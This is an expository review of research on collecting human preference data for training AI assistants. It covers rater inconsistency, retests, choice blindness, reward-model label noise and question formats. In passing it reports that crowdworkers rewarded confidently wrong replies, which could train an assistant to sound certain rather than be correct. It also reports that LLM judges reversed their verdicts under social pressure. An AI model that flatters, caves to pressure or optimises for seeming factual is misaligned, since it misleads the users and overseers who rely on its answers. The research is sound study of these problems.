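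But the instructions told raters to put following the prompt first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Someone who picked the friendlier reply would have had good reason to cite its clarity instead. Raters seldom mentioned style, but it may have swayed them more often than they said. The justifications also did not help Wang and colleagues predict preferences. A model they trained to write a justification before naming the better reply scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two replies. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when they trained it only to name the better reply.

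### Whether the gap shows a lack of self-insight

The main lesson from Chen and colleagues is that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers measure the attribute. They found almost no connection between what people say they want and what they reward when they used text measures, but they did find one when they used perceived qualities with the same people, survey answers and ratings.

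This weakens the case that people lack insight into what they value. If they had none, measuring each attribute better should not have helped. The survey had no question about length, so participants were not misjudging themselves when they left it out. Wanting informative replies is also consistent with rewarding long ones because they seem informative.

However, the results don't show that people understand their own judgments well. A participant may know that they value factual replies without noticing that length makes a reply seem factual to them. Part of the rise from 0.09 to 0.93 may also come from less noisy measurement, because the perceived qualities average the opinions of many people, while the combination of text features predicted individual perceptions poorly. The perceptions also describe each model as a whole rather than the reply a person was rating. A cleaner test would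 vary length and factual accuracy independently and ask people beforehand how much they care about each.

People's preferences can also match their perceptions even when those perceptions are wrong. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models from 2023 answer cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors with the help of Google or Wikipedia. The crowdworkers marked errors least often in the assertive replies, where errors were most common. They marked errors in 7.1% of cautious replies, 4.3% of ordinary replies and 2.2% of assertive replies. When Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample themselves, they found errors in 12.5%, 20.3% and 24.6%, respectively.

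Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), though this may be because good replies come across as more assertive. If users say they want factual answers, and a developer trains an assistant on how factual its answers seem, the assistant may learn to sound certain. The match that Chen and colleagues found between priorities and perceptions doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how factual a model seems rather than how factual it is.

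### How much history it takes to learn one person's weights

If general questions reveal little about what a user rewards, a developer might try to learn it from the user's own ratings. Chen and colleagues used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes between one person's conversations. They found clear lasting differences in how people weighted five of the twelve features, with the largest for length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies when other things are equal.

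Identifying those people is much harder. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. One reason is that the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. A user may want detail in a recipe and brevity after a bad day. The median participant had six conversations, so each half had only three, too few to average out such differences.

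Simulations confirmed that so little data should produce such poor agreement even when people have stable preferences. With realistic differences between people, the two halves of the simulated data correlated at 0.044 for length. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the amount of data, each half would need roughly 65 conversations instead of three for the correlation to reach 0.5. Developers could probably manage with fewer by showing people replies that differ mainly in length, since the differences between replies in PRISM arose by chance.

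Chen and colleagues also measured how much personal information helps predict a person's ratings. In 65.8% of cases, a model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments on length and formatting | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past ratings of each AI model | +0.13 |
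| Add weights learned from the person's other conversations | -0.02 |
| Add survey priorities, linked to text features | -0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | -0.55 |
| Use no personal information, but a more flexible method | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means about one more correct prediction in every 770. The better general method gained more than eight times as much. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants and similarly found that training on individual preferences was only marginally better than training on everyone's preferences together.

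For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each of them choose between 100 pairs of short literary passages. Readers agreed only slightly about which passage was better (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model trained separately for each person on 90 of their choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and training on 15 choices was enough for about 70%. Predictions that used the survey answers without any of that person's choices were 61% to 63% accurate.

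The advantage of learning from choices is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Chung and colleagues tested each model on ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training, and reported its best score. Random guessing on ten pairs, repeated ten times, would give a best score of about 74% on average. Successive rounds of training are far from independent, so the inflation here should be smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler method, for which they did not pick the best round, reached about 62% with the same choices, no better than the survey. Their advice that 15 choices are enough for decent predictions therefore needs a test on choices that were not used to select the model.

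Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have asked the wrong questions, that 60 readers may be too few, or that stated preferences may contradict what readers choose. Given the PRISM results, the wording of the questions is the first thing to examine. The survey asked how important it was that a text has "rich characters" or an "original style", and two readers can agree that an original style matters but disagree about which passage has one.

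### What to ask users

Users can give useful answers to questions about features they can see, such as length, level of detail and lists. Chen and colleagues recommend trying such direct questions and checking the answers against later choices. Their evidence comes from comments people wrote after reading replies, so a question on a settings page might work less well. The question should also name a situation, because the weight on length changed with the topic. "When you tell the assistant about a bad day, do you want advice straight away?" is probably more informative than "How important is empathy?"

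It also helps to ask users what impression a particular reply made. If they say several replies felt cold, the team can look for what those replies have in common.

A team should not ask users to rank general qualities such as safety and creativity and then convert the ranking into settings for length or format. Demographic questions are also a poor shortcut, since they made predictions worse in PRISM. People with the time and knowledge to check a confident reply should judge whether it is true. To learn whether assertiveness or flattery sways its raters, the team should show them versions of a reply that differ only in that quality and see which they choose.

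## Checking whether a recorded choice reflects a stable preference

If a rater prefers the reply "Oh no, in front of everyone. What happened?" to a list of tips one week and picks the list the next, the first choice was a poor guide to what that rater likes. Most preference datasets can't reveal such reversals because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely judges the same reply twice. Developers therefore have to plan how to check for reversals before they collect the data.

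### Four ways to ask again

The simplest check is to show the rater the same prompt and replies again after they have had time to forget their first answer. The developer then counts how often the rater answers the same way or, on a 100-point scale, gives a score within about 15 points of the first. Someone who clicks at random between two replies will repeat about half of their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a rate that low as a sign of non-attitudes, although a careless rater could produce it too.

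The developer can reword the question without changing its meaning. For example, "Is this response helpful?" might become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If the answer changes, the rater is probably constructing a preference from the wording. But changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, so a different answer would be reasonable.

Swapping the order of the replies catches raters who favour a position on the screen. It's best to do this whenever an item is repeated, because someone who always clicks the left-hand reply will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same. Not every group of raters has this bias; *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no tendency to favour either the first or the second reply.

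The last check compares answers to related items. A rater who prefers that the AI ask a question rather than give advice after a user's failed presentation might be expected to prefer the same after a failed driving test. If the answers differ, the rater may have no general view about when to give advice, even if each answer is stable by itself. Or the rater may think advice is more useful to someone who can retake the test, so this check needs the most interpretation.

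None of these checks can detect consistent differences in how raters interpret "helpful." Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such differences by interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria, and by testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups of people.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar prompts judged by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, for which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

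The PRISM figure is uncertain. An appendix reports a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, people may have given different scores because the replies were different. The larger set of 43,933 pairs may have the same problem, since each PRISM participant scored up to four models' replies to an opening message.

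For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. They sorted the cases into the three kinds of problem described earlier and a fourth category, genuine preferences that had not yet settled.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
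|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

Each case's classification depended on its subject, whether the reply was clearly good or bad, how far the scores moved, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. All 18 greetings and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight factual exchanges. None of the 18 cases that involved opinions, values or a task such as writing a story was classified this way.

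Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as support for their categories, but it partly follows from their method, because they called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They could have missed a real preference, such as a reasonable dislike of chirpy greetings. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a very unstable constructed preference can look just like a non-attitude. They chose only cases where the scores differed, so the 57% they classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

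Some of the 44 cases may have a more ordinary explanation. Four of the seven examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe in most detail include a score of exactly 50. PRISM participants could not see the numbers on the slider, so a score of 50 might mean that someone had left it in the middle.

PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair and 5% for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how often wording matters in general.

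### What filtering raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change the verdicts in PluriHarms. For each rater, they compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread expected from a random set of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Across all raters, a rater's inconsistency correlated with their average harm score at -0.65.

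In one simulation, panels of five raters decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The paper's main text gives 18.6% as the share of verdicts changed by filtering out inconsistent raters, but that figure may combine both comparisons.

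The measure behind these results is a poor substitute for asking raters the same question twice. It would count a rater who gives 90 to a graphic request about self-harm and 20 to a cautious one as inconsistent, even though the difference may be deliberate, and would count a rater who gives 95 to everything on the subject as consistent. Removing raters it labels inconsistent could therefore remove the people who draw the finest distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

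They also respond to the objection that these raters were not paying attention. They say that people who pass attention checks and do well on clear items are still inconsistent, and that their inconsistency varies with wording and content. This makes constant carelessness an unlikely explanation, but someone who reads most replies carefully may still rush through a greeting.

Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. They add that ordinary noise would not make inconsistent raters more lenient about harm. That argument depends on how well they measured inconsistency. Some instability is also normal in surveys. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered the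 same survey questions twice, about four weeks apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.61.

### Retests and the limit they set on accuracy

Few researchers have asked people to compare the same AI replies twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to each of several past ChatGPT queries of their own, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned three days later to judge some of the same pairs, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons. Switching to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so agreement would probably have been higher if people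 had been forced to choose.

Larger studies of other judgments also find more instability on close calls. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six comparisons twice in each of three to five sessions, changing the order of the patients and of the facts about them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. Models trained on people's choices were also worse at predicting the choices of people who were less stable.

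Raters are usually more consistent when they have an external standard. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers scored chatbots' medical answers against clinical guidelines and agreed with their own earlier scores at kappas of 0.70 to 1.0. Detailed instructions alone may not help as much. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, people labelled the sentiment of 72 sentences twice, a week apart. Those given detailed instructions repeated 77% of their labels, compared with 80% for those given minimal instructions.

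A retest also shows how well any model could predict the labels. Suppose a rater has a usual choice for each pair of replies and departs from it by mistake with probability e, independently each time. The rater gives the same answer twice if both answers are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 - e)² + e²

If the rater repeats 80% of choices, the error rate e is (1 - √0.6)/2, or about 0.11, so about 11% of labels differ from the rater's usual choice. A model that has learned every usual choice will therefore match only about 89% of single labels. It will still predict the rater's next answer better than the rater's previous answer does, because the previous answer may also differ from the usual choice.

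The calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. But the rater might instead be certain about 60% of pairs and guess on the other 40%. The rater would still repeat 80% of choices, since half the guesses would match. The best possible model, however, would match only 80% of labels. The true limit should lie between these two cases.

| Choices repeated | Limit if errors are equally likely on all pairs | Limit if the rater guesses on some pairs and is certain about the rest |
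|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 74% | 85% | 74% |
| 68% | 80% | 68% |

A model's score can be better than it looks because people don't always repeat their own choices. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of choices on pairs where people had called one reply "much better". People repeated only 74% of such choices in a retest, so the best possible score could be as low as 74% or as high as 85%. These limits are rough because only ten people took the retest.

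The calculation also works only if errors are independent. If raters remember their first answer, or misread the reply the same way twice, they will look more reliable than they are. A model's accuracy falls further when it has to predict everyone and people disagree. *TASTE* (2026), a set of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, recommends reporting a model's accuracy beside how often an average rater predicts the panel's majority, which was 74.1% of the time.

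### Choice blindness

Researchers can also test how firm people's preferences are by secretly swapping their choices, as they did with the jars of jam and tea. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then sometimes gave them the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained in confident detail why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

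In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI replies. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed only one reply, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none.

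The justifications show that this happened in different ways:

| What the justification described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The reply that the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The rejected reply now on the screen | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |

A rater who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. To notice it, they have to remember which text they chose, and a person can prefer a reply for good reasons and then forget its wording. In about a third of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice. One praised a reply for its detail about what Columbus wanted to do, but that detail was only in the reply they had originally chosen. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have taken it for a technical fault and carried on.

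The 21% who praised the rejected reply are better evidence of weak preferences. Even they may have preferred the reply they chose when they could see both, and then made up a plausible reason for the one in front of them, as Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict. Many of the pairs were probably close, too, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A rater who chose "What happened?" over five tips for presentations would surely be more likely to notice a swap.

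The 91% also doesn't mean that most preference labels are wrong, because developers normally record the click before asking for any explanation, and nobody swaps the replies. But the finding does suggest that a fluent justification is poor evidence that the person made the choice or still agrees with it. It also casts doubt on retests that show people their old answers. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning PRISM participants the instructions for an ideal assistant that the participants had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Some may have agreed because the page told them that the words were theirs.

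### Whether LLM judges are more stable

Wu also tested fifteen LLM judges. Each compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices, and was then told, without any pressure, that it had chosen the other reply. Nine accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could still read their earlier explanations in the conversation, so they could have spotted the mistake without a stable preference. When Wu had them give their initial choices without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still detected nearly all of the false statements.

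Social pressure was more effective at changing a model's choice. When Wu correctly described the choice but said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched to the other reply 91.4% of the time. Newer models may respond differently.

LLM judges can also be inconsistent without any pressure. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models, given the same replies to compare repeatedly, changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average. Most of the changes came from a few questions, and the verdict never changed on about three in ten. Developers should therefore run the repeat and order checks on LLM judges as well, which is much cheaper than running them on people.

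### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much unstable labels matter, Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the same dataset after reversing some of its 160,800 training labels. Wu measured their accuracy on new pairs and their average margin, or how much higher they scored the preferred reply than the rejected one.

Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The margin shrank much faster, halving by the time Wu had reversed 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

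Suppose raters choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2 in the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer reverses 20% of the labels at random, A is the recorded choice 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the difference falls by about half, to 1.05. A still has the higher score, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change.

A smaller margin can therefore mean that the model has correctly become less confident. But the reversed labels also changed which replies the models ranked higher. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Gains on some pairs nearly cancelled losses on others, so overall accuracy changed little.

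Wu then checked whether this affected the choice of replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the replies it scored highest from increasingly large groups. Wu judged the picks by their scores from the reward model trained on the original labels. As Wu reversed more labels, choosing from a larger group brought less improvement, and at 50%, where the labels were random, it brought essentially none. The models' own scores for their picks kept rising, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. The model trained on random labels tended to score longer replies higher. Wu did not have people judge the chosen replies or use the reward models to train an assistant.

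Errors on close calls did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the largest margins, the smaller model's ranking changed on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins changed it on 40% and almost wiped out the margin. This probably exaggerates the effect of unstable raters, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while a rater who guesses on close calls will get about half of them right. The result still matters because people contradict themselves most often on close calls.

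### How many repeats to buy

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Each person should have at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, which raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. For important datasets, they suggest also rewording 10% to 15% of items. For research on the ratings themselves, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% of items after one or two weeks.

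Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone who clicks at random, since they would have less than a 1% chance of matching 16 or more of their earlier answers. Twenty is too few to rank the other raters, because if someone repeats 16 of 20 choices, the 95% confidence interval for their true repeat rate runs from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

The developer should choose these repeats at random so that they represent the whole dataset, and can then add extra repeats for choices that are likely to be close. Slow answers may help identify those choices, since people who took longer in the kidney study were somewhat less stable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that raters who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed more often with other raters.

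### What to do with unstable items

One changed answer does not show that a preference is unstable. A rater who has a clear preference about every pair but makes errors 11% of the time will contradict their earlier answer on about one pair in five. Asking a third time and taking the majority reduces the error rate from 11% to about 3.5%, so re-asking works well when someone has a preference but sometimes slips. It does not help when a rater is guessing, because the majority of three random answers is as random as a single answer.

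If the answers keep changing, the developer can record a tie rather than drop the pair, which keeps the information that the two replies seem about equally good. It's also sensible to let raters say "about the same" or "unsure" from the start, without penalising them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged 148 of 821 pairs to be about the same.

Dropping items makes the most sense when the content gives people little to judge, as with most greetings. Dropping every close call is riskier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* started with 673 pairs that had a preference and kept only the 291 in which one reply was "much better". These pairs have cleaner labels, but a model trained and tested on them may do worse on the small differences in tone and timing that separate two good replies.

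Giving unstable labels less weight is a compromise between discarding them and counting them fully. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of what people want from robots, every participant answered the same 20 scenarios twice, and the researchers gave more consistent participants more weight when combining answers. A developer who does this should check whether it reduces the influence of a particular group or point of view, and should avoid basing weights on only a few repeats.

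People sometimes change their answers for good reasons. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated AI replies over two weeks and revised some of their ratings after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere. Raters may also get better at the task, and *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) notes that perfect agreement between their early and late labels would rule out improvement. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often can't show whether a change reflects learning or fatigue, so when someone reverses a clear preference, the developer should ask what changed. If a user first liked the list of presentation tips and then found that none of them worked, the developer should keep the later rating.

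## Choosing how to ask: ratings, comparisons, interviews and examples

A rater can give the same answer each time a developer repeats a question, but a different answer when the developer changes the question's form. Developers can ask for scores or comparisons, allow or forbid ties, show one reply or a whole conversation, and ask for reasons before the judgment, afterwards or never. These choices affect which qualities of a reply influence the rater's judgment.

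### Why the form of a question changes the answer

The classic demonstration uses bets like those in the Las Vegas casino. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. When they had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The students had also felt as strongly about the choices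 they later contradicted as about their other choices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a second experiment, the relative size of the prizes affected only the prices people named, while the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

Fourteen students then played for real money and answered every question three times. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safer bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. When asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah." Repeating either question alone would have suggested that he had a stable preference, but his choices and his prices implied opposite preferences.

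Answers can also change when the scale stays the same. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw one dictionary and others saw two side by side. Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)* gives the average prices:

| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen beside the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
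| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

The $4 difference when people saw only one dictionary was not statistically significant, but the reversal was. Hsee explains that people who see one dictionary know that a torn cover is bad but can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Seeing both makes the number of entries easy to judge.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes another experiment that supports this explanation. Students who saw only one of two CD players would pay $212 for the one with better sound, which held 5 discs, and $256 for the one with worse sound, which held 20. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with better sound. The reversal disappeared when the researchers told students the range of sound-distortion figures on the market. With that information, students who saw only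 one player would pay $222 for the one with better sound and $177 for the one with larger capacity.

Something similar could happen when a user asks about a drug's side effects and one reply neatly lists three while another clumsily lists seven. A rater who sees only the neat reply may not realise that anything is missing, so scoring replies one at a time could favour polish. Comparing the two would reveal the omission. Developers who want separate scores could first show raters examples of poor, average and excellent replies, which should help them as the range of distortion figures helped the students.

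Comparison can also exaggerate differences. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. Students who considered several sales figures together expected their happiness to be 3.3 out of 9 if they sold 80 copies and 8.5 if they sold 240. Students who considered only one figure expected 7.1 for 80 copies and 7.9 for 240. Similarly, raters comparing two replies might strongly prefer the slightly warmer one, even if users would hardly notice the difference. A difference in kind, such as ignoring the user's distress altogether, should matter to people even when they see only one reply.

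Most users see only one reply, so separate scores are closer to their experience. But someone who buys the smaller dictionary will still fail to find words in it. Sunstein (2018) notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable. For AI replies, it seems sensible to use comparisons for qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as completeness, and separate scores to check whether a difference in warmth or pace is large enough for users to care about.

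### Scores, comparisons and ties

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scores and comparisons of AI replies agree. They collected scores from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same pairs of replies, then worked out which reply in each pair scored higher. In 500 comparisons by people, the two formats agreed only 40.6% of the time.

In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of the pairs, while the formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

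Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Counting half a match when only one side called a tie, Bansal and colleagues found that one rater's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. By the same rule, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater, although this is a rough comparison because the 62.7% comes from comparing one person with a majority.

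The format in which people judged replies also affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies by a small language model. They then measured the win rate, or how often the chosen replies beat those of a stronger model. When people compared replies, the reward model trained on scores raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people scored replies, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points, respectively.

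Later work has tried to combine the formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings and also to compare the same paintings with each other. The experts agreed more in rankings based on their comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in rankings based on their scores (0.697). They had made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers.

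Comparisons can't show whether the winner is any good, so Zhao and colleagues took paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them to place the whole ranking on a scale from 1 to 5. A developer could do the same with conversations by having raters compare most replies and score a few.

Raters can also compare replies to different prompts. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), people agreed with one another 68% of the time when the prompts differed and 69.5% when they were the same. Even when each reply had lost to another reply to its own prompt, people sometimes clearly preferred one of the two. Developers can learn from these choices which failures are worse.

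Ratings are uninformative when most of them are near the top of the scale. In the 2023 study, about 80% of replies scored above the midpoint, and people gave many of them a perfect 7. Comparisons fail when trivial differences decide them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds that comparison leads LLM judges to overweight small, often unimportant differences in tone and style. In open-ended conversation, though, the developer may want to measure tone, so a preference for one tone isn't necessarily a mistake. The developer can include pairs that differ in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a synonym, and see whether that difference regularly decides the winner.

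Developers also have to decide whether to allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that instructions to raters usually exclude them, but people in the 2023 study called 30.9% of pairs equal when they had the option. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that if raters who see no difference have to pick at random, a reward model will misestimate how strongly people prefer one reply. Suppose 40% of raters prefer reply A, 10% prefer reply B and 50% see no difference. If the raters who see no difference pick at random, about 65% of all raters will choose A. The developer would get the same result if every rater had a firm preference, with 65% preferring A and 35% preferring B.

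Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of a five-point scale from strongly preferring reply A to strongly preferring reply B, with a tie in the middle. Raters may use the tie to avoid effort. A rater who calls far more ties than others on the same pairs, or calls a tie when one reply ignores the question, is probably doing this.

The wording of the question matters as much as the scale. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Asking both questions together may have affected their judgments. Even so, a developer who wants to know which reply people like better should ask that rather than which one sounds more natural.

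### What raters see and whether they explain

Judging one reply at a time shows the developer which reply to change, but some faults appear only across several replies. "What happened?" may be the right response to a user's first message about a bad day, but a similar question may be irritating after the fifth message. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), an LLM judge's ratings of AI replies fell as conversations went on, while its ratings of human replies stayed stable. However, some of the LLM judges the researchers tried matched people's ratings poorly.

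If a new assistant wins comparisons of single replies but people leave its conversations sooner, the raters probably need to see more context. But when raters score whole conversations, two of them may give the same low score because of different messages. The developer can ask for an overall score first, and then for the message where the conversation began to improve or go wrong.

Explaining a judgment can change it, so raters should record their choice before they give reasons, and the form should not let them change it afterwards. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people compared each pair of replies in emotional-support conversations on a five-point scale and gave a justification. They had no rubric but agreed fairly well about which reply felt more supportive (kappa = 0.673).

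Developers can also ask raters for an improvement instead of a reason. A suggestion such as "ask what went wrong before giving tips" is easier to act on than a reason such as "too cold". In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants scored four replies one at a time, wrote a brief improvement for each, and then ranked them. But writing the improvements may have influenced the ranking. A developer can check for this by having some raters rank the replies without writing anything. If the two groups' rankings differ, the developer should rely on the group that did not write and use the written improvements only for ideas. Never asking for comments avoids the problem, but then the developer may not discover that raters have misunderstood the task.

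### Having a model ask the questions

People who struggle to describe what they want may find it easier to answer questions about it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people, a method they call generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 chooses each question based on the conversation so far. After five minutes, it reads the transcript and predicts how the person will judge new cases.

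The researchers had GPT-4 invent examples for people to judge, ask yes-or-no questions, or ask open-ended ones. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. For the articles subject, two more groups labelled real articles, which the software picked at random for one group and for variety for the other.

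Li and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer. By the end of the session, interviews beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm this for the bread question. Open-ended questions worked especially well for articles, where they clearly beat both kinds of labelling. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less.

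The written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions about email addresses slightly worse than they were with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu", probably because they hadn't thought of universities until they saw the example. Someone who writes that an assistant should "always be encouraging" may similarly forget about users who are planning something foolish.

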